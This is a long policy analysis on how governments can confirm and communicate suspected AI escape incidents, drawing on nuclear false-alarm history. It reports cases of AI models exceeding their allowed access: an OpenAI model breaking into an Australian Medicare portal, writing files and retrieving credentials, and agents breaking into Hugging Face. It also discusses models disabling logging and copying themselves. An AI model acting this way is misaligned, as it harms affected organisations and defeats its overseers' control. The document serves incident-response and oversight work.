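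In AI incidents, a second source will often confirm what a model did but not whether it was out of control. A laboratory's logs and a foreign network's records might both show that a model entered a server, even though a contractor had authorised the test and forgotten to tell anyone. Someone has to check separately whether a person allowed the entry.

The two-sensor rule also became weaker in a crisis, when a mistake would have been most dangerous. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, on how NORAD combined its evidence. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. If intelligence analysts already expected war, a false alarm from one sensor could be enough for high confidence.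 NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a crisis it would count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

A crisis raises the base rate, which makes any single alarm more likely to be real. But while engineers can test how often a sensor is wrong, nobody can measure how much a bad month in US-China relations raises the odds that a model has escaped. Officials should take the crisis into account when they estimate the base rate, and not count it again as confirmation of the alarm.

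The same caution applies when a laboratory's monitoring goes silent. A runaway model might have switched it off, but so might a failed software update. The silence justifies an immediate check by other means, but it should not count as the second source.

### Whether the safeguards worked

Nobody launched a nuclear weapon because of these alarms, and many officials took this as proof that the safeguards worked. Brown wrote after the November 1979 alarm that the systems had "worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the faulty data and prevented any irreversible response. They thought it was prudent to start the bombers' engines, since the crews would have had very little time to escape a real attack. They also noted that many more steps were required before a nuclear strike.

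Other officials were less comfortable. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in a November 1979 memo (National Security Archive, 1979) that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In June 1980, Brown himself told Carter that the new alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

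The political scientist Scott Sagan made the most developed case against the reassuring view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Extra safeguards can make such a system more complicated and give it new ways to fail.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit this argument well. The November alarm came from software meant for testing the computers. The chip caused false alarms through a message that NORAD sent only to check its lines, and the 6 June alarm happened because engineers were looking for the cause of the previous one. The Pacific Command's plane took off because of a conference called to calm everyone down.

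Sagan also argued that the outcomes depended on luck. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, he thought officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had come during a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start.

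The evidence is more mixed for his claim that the organisations learned poorly. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, which suggests that it had learned something, and it built a separate test centre for $16 million. But these changes mostly addressed the previous failure. Brown had told Carter in 1979 that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated", and seven months later a different fault put bomber crews on alert. Until June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from computer and communications faults, although its spokesmen thought these occurred two or three times a year. Bowsher reported in 1985 that false events had not stopped, and that NORAD and the other command posts could still reach different assessments from the same information because their computers processed it differently.

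The perfect record is also very weak evidence about misses, because no real attack ever tested the checks. A duty officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had the same record. People who check AI alarms will be in a similar position while real escapes are rare. Their managers should test them with realistic simulated escapes as well as harmless faults, and count how many of the simulated escapes the checkers dismiss.

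### How often a false alarm might have led to war

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a mistaken warning. Their model multiplies the yearly rate of false alarms by the chance that officers pass each one up the chain of command and the chance that leaders then launch. The average estimate is 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

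These figures depend on several bold assumptions. One is that alarms kept arriving at the rates of 1977 to 1983, and another is that Soviet and Russian procedures worked much like American ones. A third is that a crisis most likely occurs once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days.

The chance that leaders would launch is the hardest number to defend. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the number of times, n, that leaders faced such an alarm and did not launch. The average estimate is then:

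1 / (n + 2)

The paper found one such case in calm times, the 1995 Norwegian rocket, so it puts the average chance of a launch at one in three. It found none during a crisis, so it puts the average chance there at one in two. These numbers reflect the lack of cases much more than any knowledge of how presidents behave.

The model also uses the formula for the chance that officers pass an alarm to the top level. With fewer past alarms, n is smaller and each new alarm looks more dangerous, so halving the number of alarms does not halve the estimated risk.

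We can't tell from history which end of the range is right. The chance of getting through 40 years without a launch would be about 92% if the risk were 0.2% a year, 45% if it were 2%, and 5% if it were 7%, so a 7% risk is unlikely but not impossible. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to any single value.

The model is more useful for showing how much time matters. It assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm varies around an average y. If leaders must decide within a time w, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved is:

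e^(−w/y)

In the model, officers typically have about 20 minutes to decide when land-based missiles appear to be heading for the United States in a crisis. If resolving an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average, only 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved after that time. For submarine missiles, officers typically have about three minutes, and 40% of alarms would remain unresolved. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because officers would have longer to check alarms, even though the sensors would raise just as many false ones.

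### Who could confirm an AI incident

Four sources could provide most of the evidence about a suspected AI escape. The table lists what each can usually show, but these entries are judgements because access and record-keeping differ between companies.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss | When it may fail with another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The model's instructions and actions on company machines, and often whether someone authorised a test | Anything the model does elsewhere or after it disables logging | A safety institute relies on the same logs |
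| Cloud provider's records | Which account rented which machines, and how much data they sent | What the software was doing, and whether the account holder was really in control | The model uses a valid login, so the developer and the provider both record an authorised user |
| Affected network's records | What an intruder touched and where the traffic came from | Whether a person or a model directed the intrusion | Traffic passes through hijacked machines, so the network and the cloud provider both point to the wrong origin |
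| Government safety institute | Whether the model is capable of the reported behaviour | Whether it behaved that way on this occasion | The developer supplied the wrong version of the model or incomplete logs |

The developer's logs and the affected network's records are probably the closest equivalent to a satellite and a radar. The logs record the model at its origin, while the network's records show its effects at the destination, usually with different software and staff. A safety institute that reviews the developer's logs adds expertise but little independence. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve the tracking of computing resources. Better tracking would give officials some evidence that did not come from the developer.

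A file fingerprint can make the comparison much faster. Developers can make one by running a model's weights through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short code that is practically unique to that file. If investigators find a suspicious file on an outside machine, they can compare its code with the developer's without either side revealing the weights. A match is very strong evidence that the model has been copied there, but a mismatch proves little, because changing a single number in the file changes the code completely.

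Whoever checks an alarm should ask whether a test is under way before looking for more evidence. The alarms of November 1979 and 6 June 1980 both came from tests. A memo published by the National Security Archive describes another case, in which a switch in the wrong position at a station in Australia sent test data out as real. The test team recognised the data because they knew about the test. Each AI company should keep a register of authorised tests that its duty officer can consult at any hour, with a copy somewhere the model cannot edit.

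The people who decide whether an escape has happened should also be separate from those who decide how to respond. Hart and Goldwater recommended this for missile warning because the two jobs require different judgements under great pressure. In an AI company, the separation would also prevent the manager who would have to shut down a profitable product from deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

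In a cross-border AI incident, unlike a missile attack, the best second source may belong to the other country. NORAD could check a satellite report against its own radars. But if an American developer suspects that its model has entered Chinese networks, only the Chinese operators may have the records to confirm it. Washington would then have to call Beijing before it could confirm the alarm. The first message should therefore be a specific question, such as whether a particular network has received traffic from certain addresses since a certain time. This would reveal something about the incident, but much less than sharing full logs would.

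### How long a check may take

Under the cost rule, a single flag can be enough to start a quiet consultation, so a long investigation before the first call is hard to justify, even if the model is not spreading.

If the AI system is spreading, officials can use its doubling time to estimate how many more copies there will be by the end of a check. If the number of copies doubles every T hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) during a check that takes t hours. With a doubling time of one day, a six-hour check allows 19% more copies. With a doubling time of one hour, it allows 64 times as many. Nobody has a reliable doubling time for a runaway model outside a laboratory, so the rules should not depend on the spread being slow.

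If the deadline is short, many messages will go out before the check is finished. If checks take four hours on average and vary as they do in the nuclear model, 78% of alarms would still be unresolved after one hour and 0.2% after 24 hours. A single deadline would therefore be either too late for a spreading model or needlessly early for most other alarms.

Two deadlines would work better. If there were any sign that a model had copied itself or reached a foreign network, the developer and its government would together have one hour to check the test register, compare the raw records and ask the cloud provider. If those checks did not explain the alarm, the government would send a consultation message marked as unconfirmed. The 24-hour limit could stand for other events on the trigger list. One hour is a guess, and exercises would show whether companies and governments can meet it.

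Engineers can give themselves more time to check an alarm by taking precautions, such as cutting the model's outside network access, suspending its passwords and saving copies of the logs. These steps are easy to reverse, but some precautions could destroy evidence. Switching off a machine, for example, erases its working memory, so an engineer who can isolate it from the network should usually do that first.

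## Judging a warning that comes from a rival government

Officials who receive a warning have to judge both whether a model has escaped and whether the other government is telling the truth. A rival might hide an incident, or exaggerate one so that the other country shuts down healthy systems. It might describe a deliberate attack as an accident. It might also send a warning mainly to learn how the other side reacts, including which networks it disconnects and how quickly.

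### When a message is worth believing

Suppose Beijing finds an intrusion from American servers and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington then calls to say that a model did it without orders. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an accident after the call are:

odds before the call × (chance an innocent government would say this / chance a guilty one would)

Suppose Beijing puts the probability of an accident at 50% before the rival government calls. If an innocent government would call in 80% of cases and a guilty one in 40%, the call doubles the odds of an accident and raises its probability to 67%. If a guilty government would be just as likely to call as an innocent one, the probability stays at 50%.

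A lie is less likely when it would be costly. Let G be what a government gains from a successful lie, L what it loses if the other side exposes the lie, and q the chance of exposure. Lying does not pay when:

q > G / (G + L)

If the sender's loss from exposure, L, is nine times its gain from the lie, the receiver has to expose only slightly more than one lie in ten to deter lying. But much of L is lost credibility. A government on the brink of war may care little about that, so the threat of exposure is weakest when the receiver most needs a truthful answer.

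A warning is more believable when the receiver can check its details. Washington could list every Chinese machine that the model entered, including some that Chinese defenders had not found. A government running a covert attack would rarely do this, because it would lose its access. If an innocent government would hand over a full list in 80% of cases and a guilty one in 5%, receiving the list raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 94%. A warning that arrives before the victim notices anything is persuasive for the same reason, unless the attacker already has what it wanted.

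Governments also have little reason to lie when they want the same outcome. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still convey rough information, which becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. Both governments would want to find and delete copies of an escaped model, so Beijing could mostly trust an American list of infected addresses. It should be more careful with the American account of who was to blame. A stated probability deserves a level of trust between these two, since a sender who wants a strong reaction may report 20% when its engineers think 5%. Two or three broad probability bands may be the most precise estimate a rival can credibly give.

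A standard reply is the best protection against a sender who is only testing reactions. The receiver could acknowledge every message in the same words and hide its defensive steps where it can. This matters most when the message is a question. An honest sender may need to ask whether a network has received traffic from certain addresses, but an attacker could ask the same thing to learn whether anyone has noticed its intrusion. The receiver can say it is checking, secure the network, and then answer.

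### The 1971 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. On 30 September 1971 they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which contains four duties that bear on warnings:

- Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless or destroy it.
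- Article 3 requires immediate notice when a missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with the system, if this could create the same risk.
- Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other.
- Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and may ask the other for information.

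The word "unexplained" means neither side can wait until it knows the cause. The duty to disable the weapon also makes a false claim of accident less useful, because a government that used one to cover an attack would be expected to stop that attack. An AI agreement could likewise require a government that reports a runaway model to shut down every copy it can reach and help the victim find the rest.

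Article 3 is unusual because it requires each side to report what it has seen, even if the object belongs to the other. By reporting, a government in effect asks the other about the object, and the other may be able to answer at once. Bessent's description of the 2026 channel includes no equivalent requirement. It has each government report incidents involving its own models.

The agreement has no inspections, and each government decides for itself whether an event could lead to war. Read literally, Article 3 also did not cover the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which began in computers rather than sensors. An AI rule should also cover faults in the monitoring if the other side could see the response to them.

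In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages around the clock. Under a protocol published by the United Nations, the launch notices required by Article 4 go through these centers. The notices are easy to check because the other side can watch for the launch, so each one gives the receiver a little more evidence about the sender's honesty.

AI warnings would be harder to trust, even from an honest government. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that the centres handle notices about states' own actions, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI. Some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Washington could pass on a developer's false account in good faith, so Beijing would have to judge the company's honesty as well as the government's.

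### What WHO does when a government says nothing

A receiver cannot assess a warning that never comes. China concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, and the revised International Health Regulations of 2005 let WHO act without waiting for a government to report. The procedure has four steps:

1. WHO may consider reports from other sources, such as news stories, doctors and laboratories. It assesses them and asks the country concerned to verify them before it acts.
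2. Within 24 hours, the country must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and must provide whatever public health information it has.
3. WHO offers to help assess the event.
4. If the country does not accept, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it, after taking the country's views into account.

Covid-19 tested the deadline. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice from the Wuhan health authorities about pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January. The Regulations set no penalty for a late answer, so the main pressure on a government that doesn't answer is that WHO can tell everyone else.

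The United States and China could adopt most of this without a neutral body. Either government could ask about an incident it had read about or detected, and the other would have to acknowledge the question within an hour and share the available facts within 24 hours. If no answer came, the government that asked could warn companies and other countries. Asking a question requires less evidence than making an accusation, so a government could ask on the basis of quite weak evidence.

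Unofficial reports will often be wrong. Brest (2026), in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions*, reported that an outage and an attack can look the same in the moment. The article appeared in November 2026, after a week of connectivity disruptions in the United States had alarmed the public. Someone could also plant a rumour to set the two governments against each other. WHO's rule that it must ask the country concerned before acting is a sensible protection against both mistakes and planted rumours.

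### How a list of indicators can create alarm

A government that distrusts its rival's messages may rely on its own spies, which can produce a different kind of false alarm. In 1981 the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, began an operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers in Western capitals received lists of possible signs of an attack, such as lights on late in government buildings, unusual movements by senior officials and campaigns for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe in because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow treated the reports as evidence and asked for more.

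A long list of warning signs will produce alarming weeks by chance. Suppose a list has 20 independent signs, each of which appears in 10% of ordinary weeks. At least one sign will appear in 88% of weeks, and four or more will appear in about seven weeks a year. In practice, the signs are rarely independent, because a single harmless cause, such as a military exercise, can set off many of them together.

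In November 1983, NATO staff held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which they rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war, including the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad, and historians disagree about how close the Soviets came to believing that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

Many accounts treat the war scare over Able Archer 83 as one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) describes a Soviet response "unparalleled in scale", in which the military moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them, stopped all flights except intelligence missions, and kept armed aircraft in Poland and East Germany ready to take off. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) calls the scare a dangerous and secret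 nuclear confrontation. *Standing on the Brink*, The Nation's review of Taylor Downing's book on the crisis, says the danger was greater than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

Miles (2020) disputes this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during the Able Archer exercise, so it could hardly have convinced anyone that an attack was imminent, and that Soviet bloc observers watched the exercise calmly.

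Both sides could be partly right. Commanders may arm aircraft as a precaution without believing an attack is likely, so the military measures do not show what Soviet leaders thought. But the observers' calm does not prove that everyone in the Kremlin was calm either. There is better evidence that officers sent Moscow reports they did not believe than that those reports nearly started a war.

A government that expects deception can dismiss a rival's real fear as propaganda. American analysts had to judge whether Soviet fear of war was genuine, and in a 1984 intelligence estimate they concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. A presidential advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and criticised that estimate as overconfident.

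AI has already helped to create an alarm of this sort. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in spring 2026 to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A government that receives a warning should therefore find out whether a model wrote any of the intelligence that seems to confirm it.

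Any government that keeps a list of signs of a runaway model should also record how often each sign appears in ordinary weeks, and count signs with a common cause only once. It should ask its officers for reassuring observations as well as alarming ones. AI companies could let their governments announce large security tests in advance, much as Article 4 requires for missile launches.

### Showing that a model acted without orders

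A government cannot prove that nobody gave an order, but it can offer evidence that an accident is much more likely than the alternatives. Logs can show the task the developer set and the steps the model took. The developer can also run the same model on the same task in an isolated copy of the environment. If the model breaks out in 12 of 100 runs, an accident is a plausible explanation. If it never does, the true rate is probably below 3%, which makes an accident less plausible but does not rule it out.

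A government that receives a warning can check its own systems, but it may depend on the sender to explain what caused the incident. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department could check its own systems and said that nobody had compromised them, but the explanation of why the model did it came from Anthropic. If the warning came from a rival government, the affected government would have to accept that explanation from a source it trusted much less.

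The table is a rough guide to what a sender could share. Its entries are judgements, and a company might consider some of the details more sensitive.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it could give away | What the receiver can confirm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses, times and accounts the model used | The sender is describing the same event | Little that the victim could not find | Whether its own records match |
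| List of systems the model entered | The sender is helping to end the incident | Weaknesses in the victim's network, if the list leaks | Almost all of it |
| Instructions the model received | Nobody ordered the intrusion in that session | Training methods or customers' data | Very little without an earlier fingerprint of the log |
| Results of repeated runs | The model sometimes does this unprompted | How capable the model is | Nothing, unless it can run the model |
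| Time at which the sender will shut the model down | The sender has found the source | Little | Whether the traffic stops |

The last test takes little effort but is easy to misread. If the traffic stops at the announced minute, the sender controls the source, but an attacker would probably control it too. If the traffic continues, either the sender has identified the wrong source or other copies are running.

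Cryptography can make logs harder to forge. Each day the developer could give an outside party a fingerprint of its complete log, like the one for a model's weights. A method called a Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of all the entries into one. After an incident, the developer could reveal a single entry and prove that it was in that day's log without showing the others. For a log of N entries, the proof needs about log₂(N) fingerprints, or about 20 for a million entries. The developer should add random data to each entry, because otherwise the receiver could guess short entries and test the guesses.

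This shows that nobody changed the entry after the deposit, but not that the entry was true when the developer recorded it, or that nobody gave the order through another account. A government that planned an attack in advance could prepare a convincing log. The method works best against cover stories invented after discovery, which are probably the more common kind.

Two proposals suggest what the message should contain. *Incident reporting* recommends a short summary with a model card (a standard description of the model), the nature of the failure, the state of containment, the impact and the follow-up measures. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would limit the channel to technical facts and keep attribution and intelligence out of it. They would also send clearly hostile, state-attributed incidents elsewhere.

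Leaving attribution out of a warning would protect intelligence sources and spare duty officers an argument about blame. But intent is rarely clear at first, so the channel has to accept reports of incidents that later turn out to be hostile. A sender should also be able to say that it did not order the action, as long as the receiver treats this as a claim rather than a technical fact.

The two governments should agree in advance on what the summary will contain. A company can have good reasons to withhold logs, so refusing to share them proves little. Refusing to provide a summary that both sides had already agreed was safe to share would be much more suspicious.

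### The proposals of September 2026 and the doubts about them

In September 2026, two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published recommendations on how to prevent AI accidents from looking like attacks. Reuters summarised them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar red lines, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

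"Still under investigation" may be the most useful of these phrases, because an honest sender will often know nothing more, and a later correction would not make it a lie. The red lines could also help the receiver. If both countries had promised that no machine would start such an attack alone, a government that blamed its model would be admitting that it had broken a promise or lost control. That would make the excuse less attractive, but it would also give an innocent government a reason to keep quiet.

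In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that people should judge the new channel as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. She means a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The channel has no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Her standard is fair for such a modest agreement. But the channel gives the receiver no way to test a message, so the evidence has to come from the receiver's own records or from details the sender volunteers.

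Christopher LaRoche points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice. This also makes silence hard to interpret, because if Beijing does not report an incident, Washington cannot tell whether Beijing is hiding it or did not consider it reportable.

Slow replies are ambiguous for another reason. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins, whom Baptista and Chen quote, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. An innocent Chinese government might therefore be as slow to answer as a guilty one, so Washington should read little into a delay.

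Some Americans think assurances from Beijing would be worth little. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, says that China favours international controls on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat" while Americans obey the rules. The argument is stronger against limits on development, where cheating may bring an advantage, than against a warning channel, since a country that conceals an escaped model still has to deal with it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* gives a more practical reason for doubt, which is that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles.

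Chinese experts have their own grievances. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) complains that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. Chinese suspicion extends to American models. She notes that a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

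Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more hopeful. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he says the proposed system requires the two countries only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Xiao's account of the OpenAI agent that got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test supports his view, since a Chinese open-source model helped contain the agent.

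Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Reports of harmless incidents would suit this well. The receiver could compare each report with its own records, and both sides could discuss any differences in the joint post-incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose. After 20 accurate reports, the receiver would still know little about how the sender would behave in a war scare, but it would have good reason to trust the sender's engineers about addresses and times.

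## Getting the warning to someone who can act

Even an accurate and believable warning does no good until it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI correctly told an Australian agency that an OpenAI model had got into a government server, but the Prime Minister's office only heard about it nine days later.

### The Medicare incident, step by step

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full set of safeguards in its public products. According to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics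 Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for national health insurance.

On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, responded to a senator's request by releasing almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses those documents. Times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

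| Date and time | What happened | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The model enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 35.5 hours |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking the report and alert other technology executives | 3 days |
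| 15 September | Staff confirm that the server has the weakness OpenAI described | 1 day |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the incident | 4 days |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 3 days |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 2 days |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California at the time. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, probably by mistake, since OpenAI and the documents both place it in June.

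### Where the time went

Detection took up to 54 days, longer than any other step. OpenAI found the breach only because it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Australian security agencies had not noticed the intrusion either, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why. A warning channel could not have helped during this period because nobody knew about the breach.

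OpenAI then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, even though it knew of a hole in a government server that other intruders could have used. On 5 September it promised that in the following weeks it would publish a framework for reporting cyberattacks by "escaped AI agents", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI notified Services Australia by email five days later.

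The August review had also found activity at three other Australian agencies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI notified Victoria's health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the national health institute on 24 September, the day Albanese spoke. A government contact point could have passed one message to all four agencies.

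OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems. According to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (2026), Gallagher said that someone checks the inbox once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes. Even a daily check should have found the email within about 24 hours, but nobody noticed it on 10 September. OpenAI had sent it from San Francisco at 9:42 am, which was the middle of the night in Australia. Services Australia has a round-the-clock cybersecurity operations centre, and its analysts helped investigate the report four days later. They could have started within the hour if OpenAI had sent the email to them.

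The wording may not have helped, because OpenAI presented the email as a report of a "security vulnerability", which is what an agency would expect from any outside researcher who had found a bug. On 14 September the agency's security chief was still describing the matter to colleagues as a potential vulnerability.

Checking took about four days, including a weekend. The staff were right to start repairs before they finished checking. But the checks could only confirm that the hole existed, not show what the model had done with it. Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the model had done until the briefing on 22 September, though OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email.

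The last delay was inside the Australian government. Staff at Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until about four days later. If the agency had forwarded the email on 11 September, marked as unconfirmed, both would have known about eight days earlier.

The message to the Prime Minister's office came 92 days after the breach. OpenAI was responsible for about 83 of those days and the Australian government for about nine. The government's delay did little damage because the model was no longer in the server. If the warning had been about a runaway model whose copies doubled every day, the number of copies would have nearly tripled while the email sat unread.

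### What OpenAI and the government dispute

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that there is no sign the model reached patients' records. They differ mainly on what else it touched and how serious that was.

On 24 September Albanese said the model had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that day that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had told Services Australia in its first email that the model had created a small test file, and on 28 September the company said publicly that the model had written files.

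The company also changed what it said about login credentials. In the email it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but in its later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This correction matters more than the one about files, because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has less reason to change them.

Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". The defence minister, Richard Marles, partly agreed, saying the information was not very sensitive or heavily protected, but he was concerned that the model had bypassed the protection without anyone asking it to.

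OpenAI no longer defends the delay. The company apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon went further at the hearing, saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI had waited until it knew more. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have reported such a breach within days. He also said Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites, so it had no such breach to report there.

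### A notice that stopped too soon and one that nobody sent

A warning can also reach the right government without reaching the officials who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's early warning radars, who saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike before officers established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some think popular accounts exaggerate it.

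The Australian email had to reach senior officials, and the Norwegian notice had to reach the people watching the screens. An AI warning will usually have to reach both groups. If a Chinese ministry learned that an American model was loose in Chinese networks and did not tell the engineers defending those networks, the engineers might report the intrusion as an American attack.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the country, and killed nobody. The Pakistani military publicly described the intrusion on 10 March. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

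The two armies already had a hotline between their heads of military operations, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the accidental launch at once. The two countries had also agreed to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but not cruise missile tests. The Indian officers could hardly have missed the launch, but they needed a standing order to call Pakistan immediately, without first asking Delhi how to explain the mistake.

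### How the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoid several of these problems. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Each is staffed day and night, so delivering a message does not depend on whether a particular official is awake or willing to take a call.

Most messages follow formats that the two countries negotiated in advance. A notice of a missile launch, for example, has set fields for details such as the launch area and planned date. Staff can translate it quickly because each field means the same thing in both languages, and they can see at once if something is missing. Al-Sayed argues that agreeing on short formats for AI would also force governments to settle technical and organisational questions they might otherwise put off.

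The centres also carry a lot of routine traffic. Under the New START arms treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. Staff therefore had constant practice and would have noticed a fault in the line quickly. Most of this traffic stopped after Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, although Moscow said it would still give notice of missile launches. An AI channel would have far fewer real messages, so its staff would have to practise through drills.

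Regular tests can confirm that a warning channel works. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, a text link set up in 1963, sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from books.

The centres also have some experience with computer incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for questions about worrying cyber activity, and in October 2016 the United States used them to warn Russia about interference in the US election. The message arrived, but Russia still did not admit to interfering.

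### Hotlines that China did not answer

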